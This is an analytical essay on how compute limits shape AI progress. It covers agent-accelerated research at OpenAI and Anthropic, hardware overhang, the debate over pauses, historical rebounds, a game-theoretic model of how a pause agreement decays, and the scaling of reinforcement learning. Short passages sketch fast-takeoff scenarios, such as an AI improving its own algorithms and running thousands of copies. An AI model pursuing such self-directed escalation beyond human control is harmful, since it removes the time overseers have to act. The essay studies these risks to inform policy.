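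This last weakness matters for σ because researchers can replace compute by choosing better experiments and designing them to need fewer chips. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents are still bad at research judgement and experiment planning, among other tasks. So for now they mostly add the kind of labour that saves the least compute, and they may even increase demand for compute by making tests easier to set up. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. OpenAI says that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

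The November update also gives a rough idea of how much compute matters to researchers. OpenAI asked 101 researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If those two losses are equally bad, a 1% cut in compute is about 1.4 times as bad as a 1% cut in staff. The time-horizon model with research labour instead gave staff more weight than compute, about two thirds of the total. The survey answers are weak evidence because the questions were hypothetical, but they don't suggest that agents have made compute less important.

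### Whether research output has sped up

More agent work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, while agent work rose 11-fold. But the two rates cover different periods, and most of the agents' work is too recent to have affected many finished models.

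The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, which gave METR 11 weeks of access to its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

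METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the present speed-up. Its best guess, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in research. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much, ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

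*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports a much higher estimate from Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model. They thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, something other than staff productivity is limiting the company's progress, and compute is an obvious candidate. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times the labour on the same chips gives 1.85 times the research effort, close to the measured 1.9.

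But the match may be a coincidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the staff's answers very weak evidence, because people gave them quickly in informal polls and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. METR also looked directly for a shortage of experimental compute and saw no sign that one would hold back progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

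The speed-up may instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and its agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, when it had one of about the same size, so it may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The public scores also rise in a fairly straight line after each jump, whereas a feedback loop should make the line curve upwards.

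METR accepts that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but thinks they can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This increase could be the start of an upward curve, but it is small compared with the uncertainty.

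OpenAI's published pretraining figures suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the company's progress. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell a great deal by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced part of this pattern. Better pretraining could come from more compute as well as from better methods, but a METR employee, speaking personally, said that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration.

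### A limit on chips when AI does the research

If AI has made algorithms improve faster, slower hardware growth matters less. At the earlier rates, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, of which chips contribute 0.60. Suppose progress across the whole industry sped up 1.9-fold, as it did at Anthropic, while chips still contributed 0.60. Effective compute would then grow by 2.05 orders of magnitude a year, with less than a third of that coming from chips. Halving the growth from chips would slow progress by 15% instead of 28%, and progress would still be about 60% faster than before the speed-up. This assumes that capability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and that AI researchers stay as productive with fewer new chips.

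The second assumption depends on σ. If σ is above 1, a limit on chips slows progress less as AI becomes more capable, because each gain in efficiency adds AI researchers who can substitute for the missing chips. If σ is well below 1, AI researchers produce a single burst of several months' to a few years' worth of progress, after which the pace depends on how many experiments the company can run. Chips would then matter more than ever, because the company would have far more ideas than it could test.

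OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the sharp slowdown forecast for compute growth would also start around 2028. A burst of progress from automated research could therefore come just as hardware growth slows, and hide the effect of the slowdown for a year or more.

A compute cap that applies only to the largest training runs could even help automated research, because companies could move the freed chips to experiments and to running AI researchers. OpenAI made a similar shift in August 2026, after it placed security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

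## Hardware overhang: how unused compute can turn a delay into a jump

Chips that companies build while AI progress is slow are still available when progress speeds up again. If enough have accumulated, a delay of several years can end in a jump that takes months, and safety researchers lose much of the time they seemed to have gained.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument by Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and others. They predicted that hardware more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within several decades, that the software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. Critics usually attacked the second step, because having a fast computer doesn't mean knowing how to program a mind. Shulman and Sandberg asked what each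 side should expect once the software works.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

If hardware is the limit, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The first system takes up nearly all the hardware they can get, which leaves little to run a second copy. Even if the AI starts to improve itself, its growth depends on how fast factories deliver more machines.

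Now suppose ideas are the limit. Hardware passes the level that human-level AI needs and keeps improving while researchers look for the missing insight. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or much faster and larger versions.

Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer*, concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He also doubted that hiring more people could make up for a shortage of ideas. Ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand working for ten, because researchers must wait for experimental results before moving on.

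Chess is a small example of algorithms lagging behind hardware. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same rating on an ordinary 100 MHz personal computer from 1994. Personal computers could therefore have played championship chess three years before the match if anyone had known how to program them well enough. Better algorithms were worth about 100 times as much compute, or ten years of hardware progress. However, chess programs that use neural networks run less well on old machines, so the gain might be smaller for today's AI.

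### Many copies from one training run

Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case assumes that a project able to build human-level AI has barely enough compute to run it. That assumption doesn't fit large language models, which take far more compute to train than to run.

To run a model, a computer does about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the program also has to calculate how to adjust every parameter, and that is about twice as much work as making the prediction. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text,

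training compute = 6 × N × D

compute to run the model = 2 × N per token.

Dividing the operations used for training by the operations needed to generate one token gives 3 × D, the number of tokens the training compute could produce instead. N cancels out, so the result is the same for small and large models.

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days. In the next 90 days, the same chips can produce 90 trillion tokens, or about 11.6 million a second. If each copy of the model works at 10 tokens a second, roughly three times as fast as a person talks, the company can run about 1.2 million copies at once.

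The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. In Epoch AI's calculation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, lengthening each input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens reduced output 40-fold. A 40-fold reduction here would leave about 29,000 copies. But a final training run uses about a tenth of a leading company's research compute, so the company could run many more copies if it stopped its other research.

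A reader of *Cruxes for overhang*, an article by the research group AI Impacts, gave the rough example of GPT-4, which probably took about 10,000 chips to train but can run on about 8. The reader added that the gap between training and running compute grows with scale. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train, if the training text grows in proportion, but only three times as much to run.

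So even when hardware is scarce, a company could run many copies of the first human-level AI as soon as it is trained. This wouldn't cause a jump if the new model were only slightly better than the previous one, because the company would already have been running many copies of that one. But if a single training run takes AI past an important level, such as being able to do research without help, the number of AI researchers could go from zero to tens of thousands in days. AI Impacts points out that anyone with the model's weights, the file that holds its parameters, could then run many copies too.

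A new ability may also take a lot of compute to use at first. If the earliest AI that can do a researcher's work needs 1,000 attempts for each success, 1.2 million copies would achieve only as much as 1,200 reliable ones. Its developers would then need more chips or better methods before they could use it widely, and the transition would again be more like Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case.

### Three meanings of overhang

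AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as hardware that people could switch to running many powerful AI systems as soon as someone develops the software. The calculation of 1.2 million copies measures this kind of overhang.

In *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman uses "overhang" differently, to mean how far leading companies could quickly increase their systems' capabilities, especially by enlarging their training runs, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. This overhang can be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. Other people mean the compute that a better algorithm would save, as in the chess example. *Taboo compute overhang* reports that when Stein-Perlman asked friends for a definition, the most common answer was that the hardware for human-level AI already exists.

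These amounts can change independently. Under a cap on training runs, companies could keep every chip busy serving customers, so no hardware would be idle. But the gap between the largest training run they could do and the largest they were allowed to do would still grow every year.

### What each kind of delay leaves behind

A physical shortage of chips leaves little spare hardware. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the AI boom itself began with an overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to making AI chips. Huge amounts of digital text were also available for training. The article says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, but the seven-month doubling time it gives implies less than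 200-fold growth.

By 2026 companies had used up most of that slack, and customers were renting even four-year-old H100s at rising prices. OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free up computing capacity, according to Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*.

A company with a much better idea could still take over chips from other uses. Epoch AI estimated the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, nearly 30 times the 700,000 or so at New Carlisle. But those chips are spread over many sites and most have paying users, so the company would have to outbid those users and then connect the sites. So if progress slows because factories can't make enough chips, the slowdown is unlikely to end in a very large jump.

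A shortage of ideas can leave a much larger overhang. In the decades Shulman and Sandberg had in mind, people bought computers for offices and games, so hardware kept improving whether or not AI did. Today, demand for AI funds much of that growth. If research stalled and customers lost interest, investors would pay for fewer chips, and the overhang would be smaller than Shulman and Sandberg's argument implies. If existing models kept selling well despite the stall, factories would keep making chips, and whoever found the missing idea could rent or buy a very large stock of machines.

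When a compute cap ends, developers can use whatever hardware the industry built while it was in force. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, after three years there will be 2.5³, or about 16, times as much as at the start. The next table compares this growth rate with the 1.4-fold a year that Vladimir Nesov expects when spending on the largest system stops rising, and with the 4-fold a year of recent years. The last column uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.84 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

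| Growth of compute per year | Compute after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Gain in time horizon from lifting the cap after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 1.4× | 2.7× | 5.4× | 1.6× |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5× | 16× | 98× | 3.5× |
| 4-fold | 4× | 64× | 1,024× | 6.6× |

A 16-fold increase is about two thirds of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, measured in orders of magnitude. The 3.5-fold gain in time horizon equals about 13 months of progress at the 2019 to 2025 pace, or six to seven months at the late 2026 pace. That is modest for three years of accumulated hardware, though still a serious jump if it comes in a few months. The true gain could be quite different because the estimate comes from 2024 models.

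The gain is modest partly because a cap on the size of training runs doesn't stop algorithmic progress. During the cap, better methods keep improving the models that companies may still train. Lifting the cap then adds only the effect of the extra compute and of any methods that need larger runs. A ban on all research to make AI more capable would hold back more progress, but researchers would also come out of it without the methods they would otherwise have found.

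### The argument against pauses

Some people conclude that a pause could make AI more dangerous. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues more generally that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later, so AI that arrives soon should improve more gradually. A moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge the overhang.

Sam Altman used this argument in OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because short timelines were more likely to bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" (quoted in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). But he also wrote there that the most advanced developers may at some point need to agree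 to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models.

Readers in that discussion disagreed about what Altman meant. One objected that if AGI arrives soon, companies will still have years of easy scaling ahead, so the overhang will be large. Another replied that he was probably thinking of a long halt to AGI research, after which hardware might be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Both can be right, because early AGI would leave more room to enlarge training runs, while if AGI came late there would be more hardware to run copies of it.

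Altman later tried to raise $7 trillion for chips, which fits the argument badly because it would have increased the hardware available for any future breakthrough. For this reason, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, call his argument a hollow excuse in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (If Anyone Builds It). That is a fair criticism of Altman, but the argument could be sound even if he didn't act on it.

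Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the argument itself, because they think intelligence probably has thresholds, so steady growth in hardware can still produce sudden change. The step from chimpanzee to human intelligence was quick by the standards of evolution, though gradual to those living through it. An AI that needed a large share of the world's compute might discover better algorithms and chip designs, and soon there could be a thousand systems thinking thousands of times faster than people. They see plenty of room for such efficiency gains, since a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. They add that the hardware used to train an AI can run copies of it once training ends, as in the calculation of 1.2 million copies.

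If they are right, racing ahead won't produce the gradual transition that is supposed to justify it. The threshold claim rests mostly on analogies with evolution and the industrial revolution, which people who expect gradual progress won't find decisive. The point about training hardware is much harder to dispute because it follows from how companies build models now.

### When a pause would end in a jump

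Stein-Perlman gives two conditions for rapid progress after a restriction on training compute. The restriction has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and AI developers have to be able to catch up to where they would have been without it.

A cap could end suddenly if it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it after a rival country's breakthrough. Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan for the end of a cap when they create it, perhaps by raising the ceiling gradually. If hardware has grown 16-fold under the cap and keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling that rises 4-fold a year would take almost six years to catch up, because the gap shrinks by a factor of only 1.6 each year.

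Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for how much companies catch up after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and companies return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, they resume at the old rate from the level where they stopped, so a three-year pause delays all later progress by three years. The truth is somewhere between these. A useful test is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, hardware alone lets companies catch up.

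Companies also learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the company did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. AI progress produces revenue, investment, data, new recruits and better research tools, all of which speed up further progress. A company that stops for three years loses part of each. Stein-Perlman therefore thinks that full catch-up is even less realistic than it first appears, and that the overhang argument doesn't apply at all to some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive.

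Even if AI caught up fully after a pause, it would be no more advanced than if there had been no pause. The danger is that it would catch up too fast. Suppose a developer uses up a 16-fold overhang in two 4-fold steps, each of which takes six months to train and test. The developer would complete three years of normal growth in one year. Safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, perhaps in the period when that time would be most useful.

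How much time they lose depends on how fast the last stage would have gone without a pause. If AI would have gone from nearly dangerous to dangerous in a year anyway, they lose time only if companies can use up the overhang in less than a year. The pause itself also delays dangerous AI. If dangerous AI was two years away, a three-year pause that everyone obeyed would delay it by at least a year, even if AI jumped to dangerous levels as soon as the pause ended.

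A pause would probably also reduce the overhang, because chip makers, investors and students who expect less AI development would build fewer factories, fund fewer companies and choose other careers. The size of this effect depends on what the pause covers. A ban on most AI development would remove much of the demand for chips. A cap on the largest training runs, which is easier to imagine governments agreeing on, would leave a larger overhang, because companies could still sell existing models and improve their algorithms, and so would have good reason to keep buying hardware.

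### Rebounds in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for rebounds after pauses in other industries and found none.

He used a database of 135 cost and production records and a set of 21 case studies of technological progress, and examined several hundred graphs. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then fast growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Inputs are the things a technology depends on, as AI depends on chips and cars depend on engines. He excluded pauses caused by technical difficulties within a field, as in optical cables and particle accelerators. He also considered technologies that a government had banned and later allowed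 again.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years. They didn't quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again. Heninger also notes that little money went into these cars. With more at stake, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner, which would have made progress smoother.

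Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is the clearest case of a ban that a government completely reversed. Manufacturing improved a great deal in those years, so alcohol production might have become much cheaper as soon as it was legal. Heninger found no usable cost figures, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs.

Nuclear power is an example of how people think about overhang outside AI. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules helped make them more expensive. Supporters of nuclear power say that looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold. Nobody expects the millionfold cut that would come from extending the 1960s trend.

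Heninger offers some reasons why rebounds are rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and the Asilomar conference replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year. Some have since been relaxed, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and talent returns slowly. When an industry that buys much of an input has to stop, the input also improves more slowly. Cars that break speed records, by contrast, are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the pause in racing did not slow the development of those engines.

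Most of Heninger's several hundred graphs show no externally imposed pause. The relevant cases are technologies that stopped for outside reasons while their inputs kept improving, and he doesn't count them. There may be only a handful, and the land speed record partly fits. His search shows that dramatic rebounds are uncommon in the history of technology, but it can't show how often they follow the kind of pause people propose for AI.

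In the forum discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one reader suggested another case, the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships between the world wars. Aircraft kept improving in those years, and the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold during the Second World War, by that reader's count, which weighted small carriers at 30%. Heninger found tonnage figures that suggested an overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the figures were too unreliable to use, and in places wrong by a factor of ten. A more basic problem is that the United States was at war and would have built many ships anyway.

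Another reader thought nuclear power supports the overhang argument. Engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. If the rules were loosened, the industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and supply chains, and would then grow faster than usual. This kind of overhang is plausible, but it would take years to use up, and a slow recovery is much less dangerous than a sudden one.

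### Whether AI is a special case

AI Impacts published a comment from a reader of Heninger's article, who argued that AI might differ from most technologies. In the reader's view, the usual bottleneck is research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. The bottleneck in AI might instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier AI pauses.

The argument that hardware would keep improving during an AI pause has some merit, but less than it had when chip makers depended on games and phones. In 2025, AI chips used only a small share of the most advanced chip-making capacity, so sales of phones and computers would still fund better processors during a pause. But AI chips used nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, so a pause would leave its makers without most of their customers for it.

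A cap on training alone wouldn't take those customers away. Epoch AI found that demand for running models was growing much faster than supply, so companies would probably buy as many chips as they could get even if the law limited the size of their training runs. Heninger's point about shrinking demand therefore applies much better to a complete halt in AI than to a training cap. His points about regulation still apply, because no number of extra chips can produce a sudden jump if a cap rises slowly or gives way to other strict rules.

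Extra chips would also be less useful for one enormous training run than their number suggests. Companies have little reason to build a single site for runs that the law forbids, so much of the new hardware would be in places suited to serving customers. To use it for one run, companies would need time to build faster connections or split the work across sites.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

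Hardware that builds up during a pause can cause trouble before the pause ends. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two rival countries agree to stop making their AI more capable but may continue safety research and keep adding compute. Gan examines how long each country has to react if the other secretly starts again.

The follower in Gan's main example is six months behind. It makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the second source fades as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed,

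catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ (delta) is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of this learning to the follower's own research at the start. With u at 3.9 and δ at about 13%, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The full model lets research speed up as compute and capability grow, with values chosen to give the same 12 months at the start of the pause.

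In this model, compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A secret programme that starts later in the pause therefore has more chips and takes less time to catch up, even though neither country's AI has advanced in the meantime.

Gan then asks when both countries would prefer to keep the agreement. In the example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful secret breakout 3.2. Inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race. With w months in which to react, the chance that inspectors miss it is e^(−mw), so cheating is worth on average

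1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

For this to be no better than 2.5, m × w has to be at least 0.383. A shorter time to react (w) therefore requires more inspection (m), which lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up in secret | Inspection rate needed (m) | Worth the cost? |
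|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. That point would come after 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of six, or if the leader faced a two-month delay in restarting its own programme. Halving the cost of inspection would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

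Countries with similar amounts of compute have less time. At the start of the pause, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader takes 4.4 months to catch up. At the basic inspection cost, no agreement between these two countries can begin.

These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country gains from cooperation and what inspections cost. Gan also assumes that compute grows 4-fold a year, faster than the world's stock has grown recently, and slower growth would give the countries longer. The model treats the follower passing the leader's frozen level as decisive. But in the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI better than human experts in every field, so a follower that cared only about that final goal would gain much less by cheating. Even when inspections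 deter cheating by making the gamble not worth taking, they would find a secret programme in time in only about a third of cases, so a government that cheated anyway would usually succeed.

The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. As hardware grows, breaking an agreement becomes more tempting and there is less time to respond. This makes a pause more likely to end suddenly, which is Stein-Perlman's first condition for a jump. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause, and there would be no new hardware to use when it ended. But they would have to give up the extra chips their customers want, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories as well as training runs.

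## Whether a new paradigm could escape the limits

An agreement to stop adding chips would hold AI back only as long as powerful AI needs a lot of them. A new paradigm could reach the same results with far less compute, or be limited mainly by another resource, such as data. It might also make even larger amounts of compute useful, as the transformer did. Only a paradigm that needs far less compute would escape the limits altogether, and nobody has yet built one that rivals language models.

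### More use for more compute

LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, process a passage one word at a time, so a chip has to finish each word before starting the next. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Its advantage over the LSTM also grows with the size of the training run.

A successor of this kind would give companies a one-off gain from the chips they already have. After that, progress would depend on chips again, and a shortage would slow it more, because each extra chip would add more progress than before. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026).

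### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Between GPT-1 and GPT-4, OpenAI increased the compute for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, about a millionfold. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, and OpenAI retired it. By then leading companies had turned to training existing models further by reinforcement learning. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes this shift. The models also learned to reason at length before answering, which takes more compute per answer. Progress therefore came to depend less on text and huge pretraining runs, and more on tasks with checkable answers and on the chips that run finished models.

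This was cheap at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Suppose pretraining takes 1 unit of compute, and each new model uses ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
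|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

From the first row to the third, compute for reinforcement learning grows 100-fold while total training compute only about doubles. If training compute grows 4-fold a year, it doubles in six months but takes more than three years to grow 100-fold. Companies therefore got three years' worth of growth in reinforcement learning from about six months' worth of growth in total compute. They can't repeat this, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

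Some proposed successors to language models would be limited more by data than by compute. World models, for example, learn to predict how a scene will change after an action. They learn best from first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is much scarcer than text, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

### How poorly reinforcement learning scales

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), tried to measure how much companies gain from this compute. He used two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. Using 100 times as much compute for each answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half as far. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000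 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's graph for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times as much pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much inference. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would take a millionfold increase to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, like the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips and seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord calculated that to get another such step from reinforcement learning alone, xAI would have to replace every chip with five data centres of the same size and use as much electricity as the world does in five years.

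Reinforcement learning gives a model little information for the compute it uses. Pretraining corrects the model's prediction at every word of the text, while in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

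A little information can still make a big difference. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives an example in the discussion of his *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A pretrained model that gets each step right 10% of the time will almost never solve it. If reinforcement learning raises that rate to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step. This helps explain how a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning could make models so much better at long tasks.

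In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more cheap jumps from reinforcement learning. He thought most gains after that would have to come from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

### What has happened since

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that Ord had very little data, since he read his slopes off a few published graphs. Methods have also improved. In one comparison, a newer recipe called ScaleRL gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO, a common older method. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's estimates from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and from a millionfold to a thousandfold. But the ScaleRL comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did, so it is uncertain whether the difference holds at the frontier.

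Reinforcement learning may not follow a single scaling law. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* shows that different methods plateau at different levels of performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game that researchers use as a test, and found that the best results for a given amount of compute didn't follow a single straight line on a logarithmic scale. Training agents in a game is very different from training a language model, but both results make it risky to extend Ord's lines a millionfold.

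Epoch AI adds that long reasoning is getting cheaper, like other uses of AI. Between April and December 2025, the cost of scoring roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, fell by about two-thirds.

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pretrained model, and more compute after pretraining than during it. The model's coding ability kept improving on Cursor's own benchmark, especially on hard tasks. So reinforcement learning doesn't stop working once it uses more compute than pretraining. This is consistent with Ord's claim that further gains would become very expensive.

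Cursor later went back to pretraining. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush found that a model with lower pretraining loss does better after reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports that by May 2026 the company was training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI similarly used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and improved them for 18 months by further training alone before it fixed its problems with pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had written that pretraining would return once gains from reasoning became as expensive as gains from pretraining.

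The turn to reinforcement learning therefore postponed the compute limit without removing it. Ord was probably right that the gains that took little compute would end, but too pessimistic about later progress, since time horizons kept growing fast through 2026. Because several things improved at once, we can't tell from this growth how well reinforcement learning scales by itself.

### A brain-like algorithm on a few chips

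In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that a paradigm needing very little compute is possible, and that someone will eventually find it. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with much the same structure. Byrnes thinks it runs a single general learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that design have invented farming, science and spacecraft. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that language models lack it and compensate with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

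Algorithms differ in how much they get from the same compute, so today's scaling curves wouldn't apply to a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes guesses that researchers could train one from scratch to human level on about one gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the compute that the leading models of 2022 took. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At full speed, those would do about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so his figures roughly agree.

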